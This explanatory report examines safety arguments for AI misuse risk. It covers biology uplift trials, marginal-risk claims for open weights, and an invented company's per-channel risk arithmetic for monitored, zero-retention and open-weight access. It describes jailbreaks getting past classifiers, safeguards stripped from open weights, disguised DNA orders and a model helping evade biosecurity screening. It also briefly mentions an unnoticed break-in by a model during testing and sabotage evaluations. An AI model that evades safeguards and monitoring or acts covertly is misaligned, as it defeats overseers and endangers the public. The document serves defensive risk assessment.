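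*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, is the largest public randomised trial of this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

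The models of that period did much better in tests on paper, so a good plan evidently doesn't make a novice good at laboratory work. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, people with access to Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people with only the internet.

The laboratory trial is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the models gave no help. So few people finished the tasks that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. The trial also tested only novices, the group OpenAI's High threshold covers, rather than trained biologists who might need help with just one difficult step.

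Trials are also slow. By the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had replaced the models the volunteers used. A developer whose model does well on benchmarks could run its own trial before release, but few companies would wait months for the results while competitors released new models.

### The argument that a model adds little

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both argued that their models added little marginal risk, since people could already download others that were about as capable. OpenAI made the comparison cautiously by training gpt-oss to do harm while leaving the rival models as they were, which would tend to exaggerate the risk gpt-oss added.

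An estimate of marginal risk depends on when the developer makes the comparison. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Partway through, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and once OpenAI included them, gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance. Its estimated marginal risk fell because the risk from models already available had risen.

Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases in capability can add up to a large one. Suppose experts score 20 points above the best open model at a dangerous skill, and each new model scores four points higher than the last. Every developer could truthfully say that its model adds little, but the fifth model would match the experts. Four points is a realistic step, because the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 in SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues therefore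 recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as the risk each model adds.

Developers can compare test scores without incident reports, but they usually need them to compare amounts of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts by estimating how much risk there would be without language models, relying heavily on historical rates, case studies and incident reports. Suppose a model would make a certain kind of fraud 10% more common. If there are 1,000 cases a year, the model adds 100. If victims report only 200 of those cases and the developer takes that as the total, it will calculate an increase of only 20, a fifth of the true figure.

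The claim that attackers can already get the same help is also hard to check. Two models with equal scores may not be equally easy to use. The smaller gpt-oss runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, while some rival models need many expensive processors. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only scores and that ease of use might matter too. Little can be observed about how people use open models, so nobody can tell how many criminals were already using the rival models or whether an easier model attracted new ones.

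### Judging a model against tools that do not exist yet

Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the assumption that later tools will add little to a model's capabilities has to hold for as long as anyone might use the model.

That assumption looks weakest for gpt-oss in hacking. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from ignorance of security. Better software around the model might compensate for some of these problems. OpenAI tried letting the model choose among several possible next steps and trained it on successful solutions from a stronger model, but no such method added more than four percentage points. These results are decent evidence of how much the methods of 2025 can help, but they don't show how much the methods available in 2028 could.

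Developers can fairly reply that an attacker in 2028 will have better models, so improvements to an old one will hardly matter. This is probably right for a model of average capability. It is a weaker defence for the best open model, which attackers will keep using until somebody publishes a better one. If developers stopped publishing stronger models because they had become too dangerous, the last one published might remain the attackers' best option for years.

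The inability argument is already failing in biology for the best closed models. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in that field. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, the kind of skill OpenAI's case for gpt-oss had depended on.

Developers of such models have to rely on safeguards instead. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) tested an early version of the OpenAI model with its separate filters turned off and found that it rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of these requests, and the company could also keep the filters running after release.

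Developers of open models will probably reach the same point within months. Wallace and colleagues predicted in 2025 that even small open models might reach the High capability level if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer of an open model at that level could no longer argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous, and would have no way to keep its safeguards in place.

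## Building a safety argument that assumes incidents go undetected

A developer whose model is too capable for an inability argument has to argue that its safeguards will hold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls this a control safety case. Some safeguards stop an attacker whether or not anybody is watching, while others work only if somebody notices the attack. A developer that offers one model through several channels may notice a great deal in one and nothing in another, so it should check its argument for each channel separately:

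1. Write the top claim as a limit on harm, and list the claims that support it.
2. List every channel through which people reach the model, including those for staff, contractors and testers.
3. For each supporting claim, ask whether it would still hold if nobody noticed or reported anything that year. If it wouldn't, mark it as detection-dependent.
4. Give detection-dependent claims no credit in channels where nobody can look.
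5. Recalculate the harm, assuming that attackers will choose the channel that suits them best.
6. Where the result is over the limit, add a safeguard that works in that channel, or don't offer the model there.

### One model, three channels

Suppose a company has a model that knows a lot of biology. Its main worry is that somebody without scientific training will use the model to make and release a dangerous virus. The company sells access through an ordinary API with 30 days of logs and through an API with zero data retention (ZDR), and it is thinking of publishing the weights. It will accept an expected 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. (These figures are all invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The chatbot safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched has a far stricter target.)

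The company's first draft treats all use alike. It estimates that 20 people a year attempt such an attack, and that in 1% of attempts the model supplies the help that the attacker was missing. Barriers outside the model, such as checks by companies that sell DNA, then fail 10% of the time. Finally, monitoring stops 80% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded:

20 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004 attacks a year

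That is one attack every 250 years, well within the limit. The company now marks its claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Detection-dependent? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people a year make an attempt | Police records and expert judgement | Yes, but on the police noticing |
| The model supplies the missing help in 1% of attempts | Testers attacked the model with its filters on | No, as long as the filters are running |
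| Outside barriers fail 10% of the time | Testers sent disguised orders to DNA suppliers | No |
| Monitoring stops 80% of the remaining attempts | The company staged attacks on the logged API | Yes |

The filters still work under ZDR, but there is no retained data for monitoring to analyse. Without credit for monitoring, the expected harm is 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years on average, and the chance of at least one attack in a decade rises from about 4% to 18%.

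The estimate of 20 attempts is easy to overlook. If the police learn of only half of all attempts, the true number is 40 and every result doubles. The company can't correct the estimate by watching its own product more closely, but it can report results for both 20 and 40 attempts.

Reviewers also count periods without major incidents as evidence of safety. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That part of METR's confidence depends on incidents being detected. A few quiet weeks deserved little weight, because the January break-in by an early version of the same model went unnoticed until August, although it happened in a test rather than in public use.

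### Recalculating by channel

The company measured the 1% with its filters on. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters, and the company measured 10% when it tested the model that way.

| Channel | Model supplies the missing help | Barriers fail | Monitoring misses | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged API | 1% | 10% | 20% | 0.004 |
| ZDR API | 1% | 10% | 100% | 0.02 |
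| Open weights | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0.2 |

Each row shows the result if all 20 people used that channel, so the rows don't add up to a total. Only the logged API is within the limit. If the company published the weights, attackers would have strong reason to use them, and the company's total risk would be close to 0.2 attacks a year, however well it monitored its API.

Publishing the weights could also make the APIs less safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. An attacker could practise on the downloaded copy without risking an account ban, then use only the successful jailbreak on the API. The company should therefore repeat its tests of the APIs with testers who have the weights.

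Multiplying the figures also assumes that they are independent. A model that helps someone design a virus might also help them get past the DNA suppliers' checks, and the barriers would then fail more often for the people the model had helped. This worry is realistic, since SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. The company should measure how often the barriers fail against testers who are using the model.

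The procedure also works for accidents. The argument for the pharmacists' model still has the marked test answers and the trial of planted errors as evidence, so it holds for a hospital with zero data retention (ZDR) even after the developer removes the year without reported incidents from it. It doesn't hold for a downloaded copy that patients use at home. No pharmacist checks those answers, so 60 dangerous answers per 100,000 questions would reach patients instead of 3.

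### Where a fuller safety case depends on detection

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed argument for an imaginary AI assistant that people use through an API. It considers a novice attacker with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Testers try to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long it takes them to get round the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many attackers would put in that much extra time, and how often they would succeed. The expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the damage from a success. The harm that the assistant adds is the difference between the expected harm with it and without it.

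Most of this evidence comes from testers, so it still holds when nobody reports incidents. But a few parts of the argument depend on incidents being detected.

One safeguard is account bans. The hypothetical developer logs blocked requests, suspends users who keep making them, and reports the worst cases to the police. Clymer and colleagues test the bans separately by having another team try to get new accounts, and they count the time this takes toward the effort an attack requires. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a developer that keeps classifier results can still count an account's blocked requests. Bans don't stop people who run a downloaded copy of the model.

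Another is the daily update, in which the developer retrains its safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks. Some of these come from people who publish them or report them for a reward. The filters catch others, but the developer can't train on those if it has deleted the text.

In the safety case, the developer also promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. To check whether that is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because a novice needs time to turn the model's answers into a weapon. But the month begins when the developer identifies the problem. If the jailbreak had already circulated privately for ten weeks, a correction a month later would come too late.

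The hypothetical developer relies on testers to notice such problems. They keep attacking the product after launch, search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets. This is much better than waiting for victims to report harm, but it works only if the testers find what attackers find.

Finally, Clymer and colleagues assume that the safeguards will stay in place. Part of their evidence is that nobody outside the developer seems likely to have both the ability and the motive to remove them. But anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Safeguards can also be off without outside interference, as the filters were on the platforms of Anthropic's contractors, so a developer should regularly send test prompts through every channel.

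Clymer and colleagues do not cover open-weight models in their argument. They also do not settle how to handle attacks that need only a few requests, where a developer could hardly correct anything in time.

### What can replace the lost credit

The invented company has to halve the risk from its zero-data-retention (ZDR) API and cut the risk from open weights by a factor of 20. It has five main ways to replace monitoring.

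The company could offer a weaker model in the channels it can't watch, much as Anthropic's June retention rule covered only its most capable models. For open weights, the company would have to cut the chance that the unfiltered model supplies the missing help from 10% to 0.5%. Filtering the training data is the most promising method, though O'Brien and colleagues tested it only on small models and against inexpensive attacks. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models were still immature overall.

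**Identity checks** reduce the number of attackers who get into a channel. Suppose the company's testers apply for ZDR accounts under 20 false identities and get five. If real attackers do equally well, five out of 20 use the ZDR API, which gives 0.005 attacks a year, and the other 15 use the logged API, which gives 0.003. With a total of 0.008, the company can offer both APIs.

This result is fragile because false applications don't show how often an attacker already works for an approved customer or steals its access key. Clymer and colleagues also point out that testers can't legally try everything a criminal would, so experts have to adjust the result.

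A developer can't check the identity of everyone who uses published weights. Tse and colleagues suggest that websites that distribute models and companies that build on them could do some of the checking. That would help with hosted copies, but anyone who downloads the file can pass it on to others.

In a staged release, a developer gives access to a few vetted users first and widens it gradually. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four stages during 2019, and before the last one it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That claim depended on detecting misuse of a model whose smaller versions were already on other people's computers. Staging is more useful if the developer uses the time between stages to run further tests or to let security teams fix the flaws that the model can find. It doesn't help after the weights are public, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy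 for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) stresses what developers do before release.

**Real-time classifiers** need no stored data, and there is good evidence that they work. In early 2025 Anthropic tried 10,000 automatically written jailbreaks on a Claude model, and adding classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Determined people did better in a public contest soon afterwards, when four got past all eight levels.

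The hypothetical company's 1% figure therefore depends on how skilled its testers were. An automated attacker did at least as well as the best human attempts on Anthropic's biological filters, so a company that had tested only with people would have overestimated its own filters. Automated attacks are quick enough for a developer to repeat every week.

People who download a model can leave the classifiers out. Tse and colleagues still recommend publishing classifiers alongside the weights, because they prevent some accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers. A safety argument about determined attackers should assume the classifiers provide no protection.

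**Barriers outside the model** work in every channel, including open weights, but they can fail often. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported a test in which they used simple disguises to order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 sent them. If the invented company's barriers failed that often, the estimate for its ZDR API would rise from 0.02 to 0.19 attacks a year. An attacker would still have to assemble the pieces, which is another barrier, but the company would need evidence of its own to keep assuming a 10% failure rate.

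Screening of DNA orders can improve quickly. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that suppliers' screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. However, it can only catch orders that suppliers screen.

Software patching has the same weakness. In a US government contest that ended in 2025, AI systems found 54 planted flaws in widely used software and fixed 43 of them, but a patch protects only the people who install it. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware two months before the May 2017 attack, which still hit more than 200,000 computers.

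| Substitute | ZDR API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer abilities | Available | Available, but only before release |
| Identity checks | Available | Lost, except where hosts check their own customers |
| Staged release | Available, and the developer can reverse it | Available until the weights are public |
| Real-time classifiers | Available | Users can remove them |
| Barriers outside the model | Available | Available |

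The company can therefore count on only two of the five for open weights. Even if filtering the training data cut the 10% to 1%, the result would be 0.02 attacks a year, twice the limit. The company should keep this model's weights private or publish a weaker model.

The safety argument also can't assume that most users lack the skill to remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can remove them and publish the altered model, and then an ordinary user only has to download it.

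### Reasons to review that need no incident

The numbers in a safety argument go out of date, and a developer that waits for an incident report before checking them may never do so. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, take the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself and revise the estimated risk in its safety case as measurements come in. This works when an operator can measure what the aircraft does. For channels that nobody can monitor, a developer needs to base its reviews of the argument on conditions it can check itself.

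The table of claims in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a useful model for a safety argument that assumes incidents go undetected, because nearly all the circumstances that would undermine the claims are ones Anthropic could discover without hearing from a customer.

| Reason for review | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|
| New version | A newly fine-tuned model goes into broad use, unless the change is a very small patch |
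| More training | A new model gets at least five times as much trial-and-error training as the last one |
| Capability threshold | A model scores above 60% on a test of secretly carrying out harmful side tasks |
| New channel | Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility into a model in a relevant setting |
| New test method | A new technique more than halves a model's failure rate on a sabotage test |
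| Event that someone has to observe | A model that passed its audit attempts something egregiously misaligned |

The last row shows why the others matter. An attempt that nobody observes triggers nothing, but a new version triggers a review on the day the company launches it.

On a strict reading, the limit of 25 staff would apply to any new Claude Gov model on a classified network, where Anthropic can't see the prompts. The table doesn't specify whose staff the limit includes. If it includes Defense Department staff, Anthropic would need the Department to tell it how many people are watching.

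The table has no expiry date, though Anthropic's plan to publish a new report every three to six months partly serves as one. An expiry date is the simplest safeguard against forgetting to review the argument, because the argument lapses unless somebody renews it. The other triggers are still needed, because a company's terms can change within weeks, as Anthropic's retention rule did.

Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change in a model's training data, training methods, design, tools or method of release. The method of release matters because a safety argument that relies on filters doesn't apply to a contractors' platform where those filters don't run. Developers can avoid misapplying the argument by treating every new route to the model as having no safety argument until somebody writes one.

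The invented company could set these rules for its two APIs:

- The argument expires after 90 days.
- A new reseller, internal tool or contractors' platform needs its own row in the table before anyone uses it.
- The company attacks its own filters every week. If the model supplies the missing help in more than 1.25% of attempts, the total passes 0.01, so the company starts a review at 1.1%.
- Testers send disguised orders to DNA suppliers twice a year. The argument fails if more than 12.5% get through.
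- When a new attack method appears, the company repeats the old tests with it before relying on their results again.

A review can still find that a model is too dangerous after its weights are published, but the developer can't withdraw them. Tse and colleagues conclude that hosts, defenders and others around the model then have to respond. A developer should therefore leave a wide safety margin when it publishes weights.

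### Whether the argument is too strict

Many useful deployments are private for good reasons. If a safety argument keeps a hospital from using a closed model with zero data retention (ZDR), the hospital may install an open-weight model with no filters instead. That would keep patient records private, but the developer would have made nobody safer.

Safety margins also multiply, so if the invented company triples each of its three remaining numbers to be safe, its result is 27 times its best estimate. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and needlessly burdening companies. A developer can reduce this problem by showing its best estimate beside the cautious one and spending its testing budget on whichever number accounts for most of the difference.

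The procedure removes only the credit a safety argument gets for detecting incidents, so it is less strict than it may first appear. It doesn't affect the argument for a model that is too weak to help an attacker, and it only slightly weakens the argument for the pharmacists' model in a hospital. The hypothetical company can sell zero-data-retention (ZDR) access once it has checked its customers' identities.

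A developer that uses a system like Private Safety Processing or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could also regain some of the credit by staging attacks through the system and claiming credit for the share it catches. If it caught 50%, there would be 0.01 attacks a year through the ZDR API, which would just meet the limit even without identity checks. Anthropic aims to fully automate its investigations of attacks by January 2027, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. It could claim credit for those products first and add others as it tests them.

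This procedure makes it harder to justify releasing the weights of the strongest models, which is a real loss for the hospitals and researchers who would have used them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues against judging all open-weight models as one group, since even the most downloaded ones differ greatly in capability and risk. That supports blocking only the few that exceed the limit. The paper also warns that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety".

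A developer might reply that publishing the weights would make society safer overall by helping defenders. This argument is legitimate and doesn't depend on anybody reporting an incident. Clymer and colleagues' model can represent the benefit as a lower chance that an attack succeeds or less damage when it does. The developer would have to estimate how much defenders gain, and how soon. Tse and colleagues note that the release lowers overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers get hold of better models.
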